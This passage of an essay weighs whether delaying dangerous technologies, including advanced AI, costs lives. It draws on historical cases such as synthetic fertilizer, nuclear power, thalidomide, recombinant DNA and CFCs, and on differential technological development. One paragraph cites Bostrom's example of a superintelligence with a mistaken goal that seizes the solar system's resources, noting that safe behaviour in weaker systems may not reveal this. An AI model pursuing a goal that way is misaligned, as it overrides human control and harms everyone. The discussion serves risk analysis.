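One reader told Tabarrok that he didn't really disagree with Bostrom. Tabarrok replied that Bostrom openly advocates worldwide surveillance as the response to some inventions, such as an easy way to make biological weapons. Both are partly right, because Bostrom says that general protection against such inventions would require this surveillance but leaves open whether the protection would be worth the drawbacks.

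Tabarrok also replies that some inventions make others harmless. Vaccines and better protective equipment could make an engineered virus much less dangerous. Suppose the urn contains one black ball and one white ball that is its antidote. If people draw one ball at a time, the antidote has a 50% chance of coming first. If they draw several at once, both may come out together, so Tabarrok wants many inventors working on many things. But the advantage is small unless they draw very large handfuls. With 100 balls in the urn, drawing ten at a time raises the chance that the antidote arrives in time from 50% to only about 55%.

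He also argues that faster invention shortens the dangerous period between a black ball and its antidote, which is how Trammell and Aschenbrenner reason about state risk. But faster invention doesn't help if the black ball does its damage immediately. An antidote must also reach people, and Covid-19 vaccines were slow to reach poor countries.

Tabarrok's case depends most of all on every black ball having an antidote, because he assumes that a civilization that had invented everything possible would be safe. Bostrom thinks there may be no technological defense against nuclear weapons. Tabarrok suggests that people could protect themselves from easily made nuclear bombs by constructing blast-resistant buildings and living much further apart. These changes would take decades, but in Bostrom's story people would be losing cities within a few years.

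In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković objects that nobody has to draw from the urn blindly. He wants researchers to map which technologies lead to which others, so that they can find the black balls and leave them in the urn. He thinks even a rough map would be useful, just as a good mechanic can repair a car without knowing every detail of every part. Bostrom partly agrees, since he allows that the balls might differ in texture, which would give some clue to their colour.

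Knowing in advance which technologies could destroy civilization would also help anyone who wanted to build one. In Bostrom's story about easy nuclear bombs, the physicist Leo Szilard tries to persuade his colleagues to stop publishing, but to convince them he has to reveal the discovery he wants to keep secret.

Ćirković adds that harsh political control could increase the number of people who want to destroy civilization. He names this effect after Ye Wenjie, a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death, comes to despise humanity and invites aliens to invade. If this effect happens at all, universal surveillance could create some of the attackers it is supposed to catch, though a novel is not evidence of how often it happens.

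### Protecting first, then learning

Morone and Woodhouse describe an approach that avoids both trial without error and simply waiting for accidents. Wildavsky encouraged them when the book was in difficulty, though they rely on precaution more than he did. They found five strategies in American regulation, none of them fully developed:

1. Protect against the worst outcomes, both by preventing them and by limiting the damage if prevention fails.
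2. Err on the side of caution, by planning for the worst case instead of the likely one.
3. Test for dangers deliberately, before experience reveals them.
4. Set priorities, because nobody can watch every hazard equally.
5. Learn from experience.

The first strategy often makes the fifth possible. At Three Mile Island part of the reactor core melted, yet people within fifty miles received on average less than 1% of the radiation they receive from natural sources in a year. A heavy containment building kept most of the radioactive material in. The designers had not foreseen this particular accident, but they had built the containment to limit the damage from many kinds. The industry could then study a melted core without also having to deal with a contaminated city.

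Deliberate testing likewise replaces large errors with small ones. If a company feeds a new pesticide to rats before selling it, any harm appears in rats first. However, these strategies do not determine how much caution is enough, and every extra precaution has drawbacks. Morone and Woodhouse think American regulators were not cautious enough about some of the dangers they studied. They also admit that learning from error worked partly because the natural world withstood mistakes better than anyone could reasonably have expected.

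### Starting small

People can use trial and error only if a dangerous technology can fail on a small scale first. Engineers can build one reactor far from a city, and doctors can give a new drug to a few hundred volunteers. The people running these trials decide how large they are. A trial with a contagious virus stays small only if the virus is contained, because a virus that escapes makes copies of itself and the researchers can no longer control how far it spreads.

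A successful small trial can also be misleading. If 3,000 volunteers take a drug and none has a certain side effect, the side effect could still occur in up to about one person in 1,000, or as many as a million people in a billion. With contagion, a small change can make a very large difference. If each person infected with a virus infects 0.9 others on average, a single case leads to about ten cases in total and the outbreak ends. At 1.1, the outbreak can grow to millions. Harmless experience with the first virus would therefore be poor evidence about a slightly altered one.

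Physical processes can also change with scale. Morone and Woodhouse report that some observers worried about this as companies were moving recombinant DNA work from small laboratory experiments to industrial vats.

Bostrom's *Existential risks* raises the same problem with its example of a badly programmed superintelligence. Its makers tell it to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns the solar system into a calculating machine. A weaker system with the same goal could not do this, so its good behaviour would not show that the stronger one was safe. Tests on weaker systems could still reveal the mistaken goal, but only if testers knew what to look for.

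Occasionally, a large trial has already occurred in nature. Some people feared that particle accelerators might create a form of matter that would destroy the Earth. *Existential risks* offers the reassurance that cosmic rays have long been colliding with more concentrated energy than any accelerator of the time could produce. Bostrom adds that this evidence is not conclusive, because something other than the concentration of energy might matter. Most new technologies have no such natural experiment.

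People can also increase the scale gradually and wait after each step. Going from eight users to eight billion takes nine tenfold steps. If a harm takes ten years to appear, waiting for it after each step would take ninety years. That wait might be reasonable for a new food additive, but in the middle of a pandemic, many of the people it was meant to protect would die waiting for a vaccine.

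## What the historical cases show

Opponents of delay often cite synthetic fertilizer, which helps to feed billions of people. Supporters of caution cite thalidomide, a sedative that injured thousands of unborn children. A fair comparison of such cases requires answering the same four questions about each: whether the danger was natural, whether any delay was temporary, how many deaths the delay caused or prevented, and whether people could have corrected a mistake. Smallpox vaccination supports the exposure argument on all four, but most other well-known cases are less clear.

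### Wheat and nitrogen

The chemist William Crookes, in *Address of the President before the British Association* (1898), warned that the world would soon run short of bread. The number of people who lived on wheat had grown from 371 million in 1871 to 516.5 million by then. He surveyed the wheat-growing countries and found room for only about 100 million more acres of wheat, enough to feed the growing population until 1931.

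After that, farmers would have to grow more wheat on each acre, which takes nitrogen. On an experimental field at Rothamsted in England, wheat grown without fertilizer had yielded 11.9 bushels an acre. With sodium nitrate and other minerals, the same field yielded 36.4. The nitrate came from a desert in northern Chile. Raising the world's average yield from 12.7 bushels to 20 would take about 12 million tons of nitrate a year, ten times what Chile exported. On a generous estimate, the deposits would last fifty years at the existing rate and four years at the higher one. Air is mostly nitrogen, but in a form wheat cannot use, so Crookes hoped chemists would learn to make fertilizer from it.

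The German chemist Fritz Haber patented a way to synthesize ammonia in 1908, and Carl Bosch turned it into an industrial process. *How a century of ammonia synthesis changed the world* (Erisman et al., 2008) estimates that synthetic nitrogen fed 44% of the world's population in 2000 and 48% in 2008. Our World in Data's *How many people does synthetic fertilizer feed?* (2017) finds that most estimates fall between 40% and 50%. Carnegie Science's *Green fertilizers could revolutionize agriculture and increase food security* puts the number at 3.8 billion people.

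These estimates depend on what farmers would have done without the process. Erisman and colleagues assume that other improvements would have raised productivity by 20% between 1950 and 2000. Farmers could also have recycled more nitrogen. Crookes complained that British towns flushed £16 million worth of it into the sea every year. But recycling adds no new nitrogen. Beans and similar crops capture it from the air, but Our World in Data argues that they yielded too little to fill the gap. Fertilizer also did not save four billion lives in the usual sense, because many of those people would never have been born without it, which is not a loss on the person-affecting view.

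Crookes's deadline passed without a famine. Looking back on the forecast in a newspaper article, *Machine Age Spoils a Prophecy*, Russell reported that a surplus had left wheat farmers in distress. The economist Joseph Davis studied the failed forecast in 1932 and concluded, according to *In Memoriam Joseph Stancliffe Davis* (1975), that politics and society hold back living standards more than natural limits do. Crookes had also underestimated the available land. He doubted that Canada could add much, for example, but by 1930 its farmers were growing wheat on more than 20 million acres.

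Synthetic fertilizer contributed little to the surplus, because most farmers began to use large amounts only after the Second World War. A ten-year delay to Haber's process would therefore probably have caused little hunger. It might have saved lives, because the process also supplied ammonia for explosives. Germany used it to keep making munitions in the First World War after a blockade cut off Chilean nitrate. Erisman and colleagues think the Allies might have won quickly without it, though Germany also had another, less efficient way to capture nitrogen.

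The shortage Crookes feared was only partly natural, since it came from population growth as well as the limits of the soil. Fertilizer has also caused pollution. Farmers used roughly 100 million tonnes of synthetic nitrogen in 2005, but only 17 million tonnes ended up in what people ate, and much of the rest polluted air and water. Farmers can gradually reduce this pollution by wasting less, but they can no longer do without the fertilizer. The magazine Rural 21 reports that 1.78 billion people a year eat food that depends on imported fertilizer or on imported gas for making it. Stopping fertilizer production for ten years would have starved few people in 1913 but would cause mass starvation now.

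### Nuclear power and the coal that replaces it

In 1979 Wildavsky had argued that people who reject a nuclear plant may get their electricity from coal, which also kills. Kharecha and Hansen (2013), in *Prevented Mortality and Greenhouse Gas Emissions from Historical and Projected Nuclear Power*, estimated how many more people would have died if fossil fuels had generated all the world's nuclear electricity between 1971 and 2009. They used European death rates that cover accidents and air pollution at every stage from mining to waste disposal:

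| Source of electricity | Deaths per terawatt-hour | Deaths per year from the output of one large reactor |
|---|---|---|
| Coal | 28.7 | 226 |
| Natural gas | 2.8 | 22 |
| Nuclear | 0.07 | 0.6 |

The last column assumes a one-gigawatt reactor that runs 90% of the time and so produces about 7.9 terawatt-hours a year.

Kharecha and Hansen then assumed that coal would have replaced reactors that ran at more than 65% of capacity and gas would have replaced the others, so coal replaced about 95% of the nuclear electricity. On these assumptions, nuclear power prevented about 1.84 million deaths and caused about 4,900. The death rate they used for coal could be four times too high or too low, so the number of deaths prevented could be below half a million or, according to World Nuclear News' *Life-saving case for nuclear*, above 7.5 million.

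The energy researcher Benjamin Sovacool and colleagues disputed the estimate. Kharecha and Hansen replied in *Response to comment on "Prevented mortality and greenhouse gas emissions"* (2013) that they had never treated nuclear power as the only major alternative to fossil fuels, and that they had given average death rates with ranges, not just the worst figures for coal.

Their total counts the lives saved by reactors that ran, so it doesn't measure the deaths caused by delaying others. At the death rates they use, delaying one large reactor by ten years causes about 2,250 deaths if coal fills the gap, about 220 if gas does, and almost none if wind or hydropower does. Fossil fuels often fill the gap. In the fiscal year after the Fukushima accident of 2011, Japan's nuclear output fell by 63% and its output from fossil fuels rose by 26%. Japan later restarted some reactors, but many other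 delays became permanent. From the 1970s onwards, American utilities cancelled more than 100 planned reactors, partly because of fear of accidents, but also because costs were rising and demand for electricity was growing more slowly than expected.

Air pollution is a human-made danger, so this case supports only a broader version of the exposure argument that also covers human-made risks. People have also survived reactor accidents and learned from them. By 2006, United Nations scientists could firmly attribute 43 deaths to radiation from the 1986 Chernobyl accident. Others expect tens of thousands of cancer deaths in the long run, but even that would be a small fraction of 1.84 million.

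The spread of nuclear weapons would be much harder to correct. India made the plutonium for its first nuclear test, in 1974, in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Kharecha and Hansen left the spread of weapons out because they thought it was too uncertain to estimate meaningfully. Suppose that a nuclear war would kill 100 million people. If civilian nuclear power raised the chance of such a war by 1.84 percentage points over the whole period, the expected deaths would equal the 1.84 million that nuclear power prevented. Nobody knows whether the real effect was larger or smaller.

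### Testing drugs before or after people take them

Drug regulators have to choose between anticipation and resilience when a company wants to sell a new medicine. Clark (1980), in *Witches, Floods, and Wonder Drugs*, compared the United States, which required long tests before a drug went on sale, with Britain, which allowed earlier sale and relied more on watching for side effects afterwards. He reported that studies largely favoured the British system, because American caution was expensive and discouraged new drugs but did not seem to make them any safer. But he warned that these studies had methodological problems and were inconclusive.

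Thalidomide is the usual counterexample to such studies. A German company began selling it in 1957, and doctors in dozens of countries gave it to pregnant women for nausea. More than 10,000 children were born with missing or malformed limbs and other injuries before the company withdrew it in Germany in November 1961. In the United States, Frances Kelsey of the Food and Drug Administration refused to approve it without better evidence of safety. Fewer than 20 American children are known to have been injured, mostly because doctors handed out free samples. West Germany, with less than a third of America's population, had several thousand cases. At the same rate, the United States would have had more than 10,000.

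Kelsey did this under the existing law, however. Congress made the rules stricter in 1962, after the disaster, and Clark's studies judged those stricter rules a mistake. Someone can accept the lesson of thalidomide and still think American regulators later became too slow.

Watching for side effects can be slow too. British doctors began to prescribe the heart drug practolol in 1970. It damaged some patients' eyes, but doctors did not publish the connection until 1974. The manufacturer withdrew the drug from general use in 1975, which protected later patients, but some earlier patients had already lost their sight permanently.

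The harm done by delaying a drug depends on what the drug does. Take an invented example of a drug that would prevent 1,000 deaths a year. Two more years of testing would lead to 2,000 deaths that the drug would have prevented. Suppose that one such drug in twenty has a hidden danger that would kill 10,000 people before doctors noticed, and that the tests would reveal it. The tests would then prevent 500 deaths on average, fewer than the delay would cause. If the drug were instead a sleeping pill with the same risk that worked no better than those already on sale, the delay would cause no deaths and the tests would still prevent 500 on average. Thalidomide was much closer to the sleeping pill. One rule for all drugs is therefore likely to be too strict for some and too lax for others.

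Clark also worried about testing that never ends. If a chemical appears harmless in one test, someone can always demand a more sensitive test, or a test on another animal. He compared this to the witch trials of early modern Europe, in which inquisitors took a denial as a reason for more torture. No result could have shown that the accused was innocent, just as no test result can show that a chemical is safe under a policy of trial without error.

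Clark noted that doctors now use many drugs for purposes nobody had in mind when developing them. Thalidomide became one of these drugs when American regulators approved it for a complication of leprosy in 1998 and for a blood cancer in 2006, with strict rules to prevent pregnant women from taking it. A permanent ban would have deprived those patients of a useful treatment, while Kelsey's delay did almost no harm.

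### A seven-month pause in genetic engineering

In 1971 the American biochemist Paul Berg planned to put DNA from a monkey virus into a kind of bacteria that lives in the human gut. The virus causes tumours in hamsters, and Berg postponed the experiment after other scientists asked what would happen if the bacteria escaped. In July 1974 he and ten colleagues publicly asked researchers everywhere to hold off on two kinds of work with recombinant DNA, which is DNA joined from different organisms. One was giving bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance, and the other was giving them DNA from tumour-causing viruses.

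About 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and agreed to resume most recombinant DNA research under safeguards. Riskier experiments required more secure laboratories and bacteria weakened so that they would die outside the lab. The National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, turned these principles into detailed guidelines in 1976.

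The pause itself did little harm, because it lasted only seven months and left most biology untouched. Scientists first made human insulin in bacteria in 1978, and in the meantime diabetics could use insulin from pigs and cattle. The guidelines probably caused more delay than the pause. A Harvard team, for example, had to take its work on the human insulin gene to a high-security laboratory in England. But the institutes began to relax the rules in 1979, once researchers were less worried.

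The benefit of the pause is harder to judge. Morone and Woodhouse reported in 1988 that scientists had carried out thousands of recombinant DNA experiments without any known harm to health. If the feared dangers were never real, the pause prevented nothing. But scientists could not have known that in 1974, so the pause may still have been reasonable, just as it can be reasonable to insure a house that never burns down.

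Researchers also learned about the dangers without waiting for an accident. In a study published in 1979, they put DNA from a mouse tumour virus into bacteria and exposed mice to the bacteria. The mice were far less likely to become infected than if they had received the virus itself. Morone and Woodhouse recommend this kind of deliberate test, which shows that people can still learn about a technology's dangers while it is restricted.

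Conditions were unusually good for a pause. Only a few laboratories could do the work, their scientists mostly knew each other, and nobody was selling products yet. Even so, the pause did not stop the Soviet Union, which at about the same time was setting up a secret organisation, Biopreparat, to use the new genetics in biological weapons.

### Refrigerators and the ozone layer

In the 1920s a leaking refrigerator could kill a family, because manufacturers filled them with poisonous gases such as sulphur dioxide. The American engineer Thomas Midgley and his colleagues found replacements called chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which are hardly poisonous and do not burn. Midgley demonstrated both properties in 1930 by breathing in some of the gas in front of an audience and using it to blow out a candle.

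A ten-year delay would not have revealed the danger of CFCs. Tests for toxicity and flammability would have found nothing, and nobody had a reason to look for harm 20 kilometres above the ground. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that CFCs are stable enough to drift up to that height unchanged, where strong ultraviolet light breaks them apart and releases chlorine. Each chlorine atom can then destroy many thousands of molecules of ozone, the gas that shields people from ultraviolet light. By then, companies were making about 800,000 tonnes a year of the two main CFCs.

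The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, before anyone had observed clear damage. In 1985 British scientists reported that ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by about 40% each spring. Nobody had predicted so large a loss there. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987. It at first required them only to halve CFC production, but they soon strengthened it into a complete phase-out. In a 2009 simulation by Paul Newman and colleagues, the world without such controls would have lost two-thirds of its ozone by 2065.

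The phase-out of CFCs is the best historical case of people correcting an error that affected the whole Earth. Evidence of the harm came more than forty years after CFCs were introduced. CFCs stay in the air for decades, so scientists don't expect the Antarctic ozone layer to recover until the 2060s. Premise 4 of the trial-and-error argument still held, because the damage grew slowly enough for people to stop it.

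Theory mattered as much as experience, though. Without the work of 1974, scientists would have taken longer to explain the ozone loss over Antarctica, and companies would have made more CFCs in the meantime. Correction was also easier because a few large companies made most of the world's CFCs and could develop substitutes. Many of those substitutes turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, so governments agreed in 2016 to cut them back as well.

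People were also lucky in their choice of chemical. Bromine destroys ozone far more efficiently than chlorine. The chemist Paul Crutzen, who shared a Nobel Prize with Molina and Rowland, pointed out that if industry had used bromine compounds instead of CFCs, an ozone hole could have covered the whole world in the 1970s, before anyone understood the cause.

### Easter Island

Easter Island, or Rapa Nui, is Deutsch's main example of a society that fell because it knew too little. In the traditional story, the islanders cut down their palm forest, partly to move their giant statues, and by the 1600s this had led to famine, war and a collapse in population. Writers such as Jared Diamond tell the story as a warning against using up natural resources. Deutsch instead concludes that the islanders needed new ideas more than restraint.

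Easter Island's population may never have collapsed in the 1600s. A severe fall in population reduces genetic variation in later generations, because they descend from fewer people. In *Ancient Rapanui genomes reveal resilience and pre-European contact with the Americas*, Moreno-Mayar and colleagues (2024) looked for this effect in the remains of 15 islanders and found no sign of such a collapse. The remains date from 1670 to 1950, according to ZME Science's *Legendary Easter Island navigators probably made return trips to South America*. Nature Asia reports that the population seems to have grown steadily until the 1860s, when Peruvian slave raiders took away a third of it. Moreno-Mayar told the University of Copenhagen (2024) that he considers the story of ecological suicide part of a colonial narrative.

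Archaeologists have found similar evidence. The islanders covered some of their fields with stones to keep the soil moist and fertile. A satellite survey, also published in 2024, found that these gardens covered too little land to have fed more than a few thousand people. European visitors in 1722 estimated that about that many people lived there, so there may never have been a much larger population to collapse.

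Fifteen genomes might not reveal a moderate population decline, and they would not reveal a political breakdown that killed few people. The forest did disappear, though probably in part because rats that arrived with the first settlers ate the palm seeds. But the islanders seem to have coped with its loss using fairly simple methods.

Deutsch could reply that ignorance ruined the islanders in the end. They could not fight off the raiders or treat the smallpox that a few returning captives brought home, and by 1877 only about 110 people were left. This is a good reason for a society not to fall far behind its neighbours in technology, but a weaker reason for humanity as a whole to hurry, since humanity has no neighbours as far as anyone knows. The danger the islanders faced was also human-made, since it came on other people's ships.

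### What such cases can prove

| Case | Natural danger? | Temporary delay? | Cost or saving | Could people correct an error? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic fertilizer | Partly | No real delay | Ten years' delay would probably have cost little, a permanent halt a great deal | Pollution, slowly |
| Nuclear power | No | Sometimes | About 2,250 deaths per large reactor delayed ten years, if coal replaces it | Accidents, mostly; the spread of weapons, perhaps not |
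| Drug approval | Mostly | Usually | Prevented thousands of injuries from thalidomide; cost lives when the drug was good | Only for later patients |
| Recombinant DNA | No | Yes, seven months | Small cost, unknown saving | Probably, unless a new microbe spread |
| CFCs | No | No, a permanent phase-out | Saved most of the ozone layer | Yes, over about eighty years |
| Easter Island | No | No delay | Unknown | Apparently, until the raids |

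Of the dangers in these cases, only the diseases that drugs treat are mostly natural. The other cases provide little evidence about whether delay would expose people to asteroids, eruptions or new plagues. They fit a broader claim, that new technology often solves problems created by population growth or by older technology. That may well be true, but it is no reason to think that nature is especially dangerous.

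None of the cases involves an error that could plausibly have killed everyone. Somebody survived each mistake to learn from it, but that is true of any history people can study. Such a record would be fairly likely even if each technology had carried a small risk of ruin. Before crediting American regulation with the country's good record, Morone and Woodhouse list other possible explanations. People may have been lucky, the harm may not have appeared yet, or people may have dealt with each danger separately without learning anything that would help with the next.

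People also choose examples that suit their conclusions. Clark noticed in 1980 that researchers had studied technologies whose dangers people recognised too late, but not restrictions on things that were never dangerous. That selection makes delay look wise. He also collected cases in which prevention backfired, which favour the opposite conclusion. For example, when managers put out every small forest fire, brush built up and fed larger ones. Nobody drew either set of examples at random, so neither shows how often caution is worthwhile.

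The basic facts of a famous example may be wrong. Clark wrote that the witch hunts killed half a million people, but most historians now estimate about 50,000. The collapse on Easter Island, from which Deutsch and Diamond drew different lessons, probably did not happen.

Every estimate of the harm caused by a delay also depends on a guess about what people would have done otherwise. If Kharecha and Hansen's calculation assumes gas instead of coal, the estimated deaths fall by a factor of ten. A better method is to compare places that treated the same technology differently at the same time. Britain and the United States regulated drugs differently, which allowed a comparison that Clark considered almost unique. Researchers cannot make such a comparison for the ozone layer, because all countries share it.

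## Delaying some technologies and speeding others

Premise 3 of the exposure argument is that delaying dangerous technology delays protection against nature. This would be true almost by definition if all technological development stopped, but delaying one technology delays only the protection that depends on it. The legislature that banned bird-flu experiments, for example, did not stop astronomers from searching for asteroids or farmers from storing grain. People can also use the years of delay to speed up other protections.

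### Changing the order of inventions

Bostrom turned this idea into a principle in *Existential risks* and called it "differential technological development". He doubted that a ban could completely prevent the development of a profitable technology. But people can affect how fast technologies develop, and sometimes which comes first. He therefore advised slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the dangers of other technologies. In biology, this meant promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective equipment and diagnostic tests, and delaying biological weapons for as long as possible.

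Natural dangers had only a small place in the 2002 version. In 2019 Bostrom reworded the principle to favour technologies that reduce existential risks "posed by nature or by other technologies". The physicist Nielsen quotes this passage in *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (2024). The reworded principle answers the exposure argument directly, since someone who fears asteroids can pay for telescopes and still oppose the bird-flu experiments.

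Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, give a fuller account. They call a technology *risk-increasing* if it does gradual harm or could cause a catastrophe, and they distinguish three kinds of technology that reduce such risks:

- A *safety technology* modifies the risky technology itself. Electronic locks on nuclear weapons, for example, prevent anyone without the code from arming them.
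- A *defensive technology* limits the harm without changing the risky technology, as a vaccine would against an engineered virus.
- A *substitute technology* provides the same benefit with less risk, as solar panels do when they replace a coal plant.

All three definitions concern dangers that come from technology. An asteroid telescope therefore fits none of them, though it fits Bostrom's 2019 wording.

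The order of inventions can matter even if people eventually invent everything. Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, suggests that vaccines could have come before long sea voyages and would have prevented the epidemics that devastated the Americas. This is plausible for smallpox, because vaccination with cowpox needs no laboratory. It is much less plausible for measles, because scientists could not make that vaccine until they learned to grow the virus in cells in the 1950s.

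People can speed up a chosen technology, as they did with solar power. Sandberg reports that the price of solar panels has fallen by about 20% each time the total number shipped has doubled. At that rate, ten doublings cut the price by almost 90%, so governments that paid for early panels also made later ones cheaper.

### Sorting some examples

A vaccine platform is a method of making vaccines that can be reused for different diseases. With the mRNA platform used for Covid-19 vaccines, for example, manufacturers change only the genetic instructions for each new disease. Gene synthesis means making DNA to order from a written sequence.

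| Technology | Natural danger it reduces | Danger it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Asteroid surveys | Impacts | Almost none unless someone can steer asteroids |
| Food reserves | Famine after an eruption or impact | Almost none |
| Pathogen detection | Epidemics | Loss of privacy |
| Vaccine platforms | Epidemics | Some knowledge that could help an attacker |
| Gene synthesis | Epidemics, because vaccine research goes faster | People could build a pathogen from its sequence |
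| Advanced AI | Possibly all of them | Possibly an existential catastrophe |

Premise 3 is weak for the first four technologies in the table, because a government could keep working on them while delaying both bird-flu experiments and advanced AI. In 2002 Bostrom described several of these measures as fairly cheap. He thought monitoring epidemics and stockpiling medicines would probably be worth the money even apart from existential risk.

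Gene synthesis and advanced AI are harder to classify, because each both protects and endangers people.

### What a general technology adds

Some people expect advanced AI to be the fastest way to develop many protections, including new vaccines, asteroid deflectors and food that grows without sunlight. If they are right, delaying AI would delay all of these. Sandberg admits that general-purpose technologies are a difficult case for the principle, because their effects are varied and hard to predict.

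However, people can get some of this protection without the general technology, so they don't lose that part by delaying it. For example, astronomers have already found most large asteroids, which by Ord's figures lowers the chance of an impact from 1 in 6,000 to 1 in 120,000. Someone who delays advanced AI for a century therefore gives up protection against only the remaining risk.

The same subtraction works for deaths. Suppose that a danger kills L people a year on average. A general technology would prevent a share f of these deaths, and a specific measure available now would prevent a smaller share s, all of them deaths that the general technology would also have prevented. Delaying the general technology for D years then costs

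(f − s) × L × D lives.

An epidemic as intense as that of 1918 would kill about 46 million people today and should occur about once in 400 years, so L is 115,000. Imagine that advanced AI would prevent 90% of these deaths, while better air filters, early detection and stocks of vaccine would prevent 60%. These percentages are invented. Over ten years, the results are:

| Policy | Deaths prevented |
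|---|---|
| Advanced AI now | 1,035,000 |
| Specific measures now, advanced AI in ten years | 690,000 |
| Cost of the delay | 345,000 |

Someone who blamed the delay for all 1,035,000 deaths would make it look three times as costly as it is.

The delay also gives researchers time to reduce the transition risk. If a failed launch would kill all eight billion people, 345,000 deaths equal a transition risk of about 0.004%. Counting only epidemics and launch failures, the delay therefore saves lives if it cuts the transition risk by more than 0.004 percentage points, or by more than 0.013 points with no specific measures.

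The specific measures reduce deaths from the delay only if people adopt them. If governments took four years to install them, the delay would cause 621,000 deaths. If governments never installed them, it would cause the full 1,035,000, though governments could have prevented two-thirds of those deaths without ending the delay.

Bostrom's case for an early launch depends mainly on a cure for ageing, so subtracting the benefits of specific protection weakens it little. About 62 million people die each year, and no measure available now would save most of them for long.

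It also makes little difference to the survival count, because the natural risk there is so small. McAleese calculates that delaying advanced AI by a year would add about 0.0001 percentage points of natural risk. He guesses that a year of safety research would cut the risk from AI by about one percentage point, which is 10,000 times as much. He thinks the best argument for speed is instead that AI could protect people from other new technologies, such as engineered pathogens.

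People could also keep using existing AI during a delay. In an interview that Reed summarised, an AI safety researcher argued that society could spend years learning to use existing models better even if developers trained no new ones. Some of the medical research that people hope for from future AI could therefore continue, though nobody knows how much.

### Protection and danger from the same research

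Delaying a risky technology does more harm when protective technologies depend on it. Gene synthesis lets researchers start work on a vaccine as soon as someone publishes a virus's genetic sequence, without waiting for a sample, but it could also let someone build the virus from the same sequence. *Evolution of the polycrisis* describes a more general "ratchet effect", in which people combine existing technologies into more complex ones as part of a self-reinforcing loop of innovation. Delaying a widely used component can therefore delay protections that nobody has thought of yet.

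One reply is to delay the smallest possible step. Companies that sell DNA can check each order and refuse the few that look dangerous, while vaccine researchers continue to receive theirs. Sandberg thinks this screening must do more than compare orders with a list of known pathogens, because an attacker might order something new. Synthesis machines that fit on a laboratory bench will need their own safeguards, since their owners can make DNA without ordering it from a company.

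Another reply is that researchers could seek the same protection by developing a vaccine that works against all influenza viruses, instead of making bird flu more contagious to learn which strains to prepare for. If they succeeded, few people would have died because of the ban in the imaginary country, even when the natural strain arrived. But decades of research have not yet produced such a vaccine, so this approach might be slower.

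A model in *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* seems to favour faster science even though science produces weapons as well as protection. Large organisations get new technology at once, and small ones, which might include terrorists, get it T years later. If s and o are the shares of new technology that are protective and offensive, and g is the growth rate of science, the ratio of large organisations' protection to small organisations' weapons is

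(s ÷ o) × (1 + g)^T.

With a lag of 20 years, doubling growth from 2% to 4% a year raises this ratio by 47%. But halving o, by delaying or preventing half of the offensive technology, doubles the ratio at any growth rate. So under this model, if people can separate the two kinds of research, they have more reason to hold back the offensive kind than to speed up everything. Trammell and Aschenbrenner similarly think that supporting vaccines while discouraging pathogen engineering may well reduce pandemic risk more than speeding or slowing all research.

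The advantage of speed also depends on the lag. According to the paper, if AI gave small organisations immediate access to half of the newer technology, doubling growth would raise the ratio by only about 15%.

### Telling protection from danger in advance

The principle is useless if nobody can tell which technologies are protective. In the 1960s the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev studied how surfaces reflect radar. Military censors saw no value in the work and let him publish it, and American engineers later used it to design stealth aircraft.

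Nielsen argues that people often disagree about what counts as protection even when they know how a technology works. A country with a missile shield might be more willing to attack first because it has less to fear from retaliation. Even vaccines could help an attacker protect his own side before releasing a disease. In 2002 Bostrom listed superintelligence among the technologies especially worth promoting, partly because it could speed up defences against dangerous nanotechnology. Nielsen suspects that few people would now call work on superintelligence protective, and points out that superintelligence would make things worse if it helped attackers more than defenders.

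Sandberg agrees that such predictions are often unreliable but thinks some are fairly easy. The danger may follow from what defines the technology, as when researchers set out to make a virus more contagious. Anyone can see without a detailed forecast that an escape could be serious. Prediction is also easier when a technology improves in small steps or spreads slowly enough for people to watch its effects.

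Protection against nature is usually easier to recognise than protection against people. An enemy can respond to a missile shield by building more missiles, whereas a grain store doesn't make a volcano more likely to erupt. Diseases are a partial exception, because viruses evolve in response to immunity.

This difference also limits another objection. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) is pessimistic about relying on defensive technology because defences would have to work against every weapon of mass destruction. *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2017) describes a hypothetical case with a million possible biological attacks, each needing a defence that takes a year to develop. Developing the defences one at a time would take a million years, and people would still have to deploy each one and decide to use it in time.

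Both works give good reasons to delay biological weapons as well as develop vaccines. Unlike a natural outbreak, an attacker can look for a disease that no vaccine stops. Vaccines and food reserves can therefore greatly reduce natural risk even if they could never stop every deliberate attack.

### When somebody ignores the delay

A delay can fail because one developer refuses to take part. Suppose that a project is harmful, but each laboratory able to carry it out has a 5% chance of wrongly judging it safe. If the laboratories decide independently, the chance that at least one goes ahead is

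1 − 0.95^n,

where n is the number of laboratories. It is 40% with ten laboratories and 92% with fifty. Philosophers call this the "unilateralist's curse".

Sandberg points out that the same arithmetic helps protective research. If each of ten funders has only a 20% chance of seeing the value of a new vaccine, there is still an 89% chance that at least one will pay for it. Speeding up protective research is often easier than delaying a dangerous technology, because it does not require everyone to agree.

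Nielsen thinks Bostrom was too dismissive of imperfect bans. The locks on his house would not stop a determined burglar, he writes, but he still benefits from having them. If a ban makes a dangerous technology arrive in twenty years instead of ten, people gain ten years to prepare. But if a technology would destroy everything the first time someone used it, and no defence is possible, a ban must hold for as long as the danger lasts.

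Sandberg reviewed many past bans and found that none worked perfectly, but some worked much better than others. Bans tended to work when the technology needed large, expensive and visible equipment, when few people wanted it, or when one body could decide on a ban and enforce it. Governments have slowed the spread of nuclear weapons partly because uranium is difficult to enrich, and in 1995 they agreed to ban blinding laser weapons before any army had used them in battle. They have had far less success with recreational drugs, which many people want and small, hidden laboratories can make.

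Bird-flu experiments fall in between. Few people want to do them, but a small laboratory is enough. Demand for advanced AI is enormous, but training the most capable models takes very large data centres. The researcher in Reed's interview thinks fewer than ten company heads and political leaders could substantially slow frontier development. Such a small number would make coordination easier, though each would still have a strong reason to continue.

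In a model of technology races, *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* finds that sanctions that slow down unsafe developers generally reduce unsafe behaviour, even when the sanctions are inefficient. But very efficient sanctions can do harm by suppressing fast development that carries little risk.

### Keeping a delay temporary

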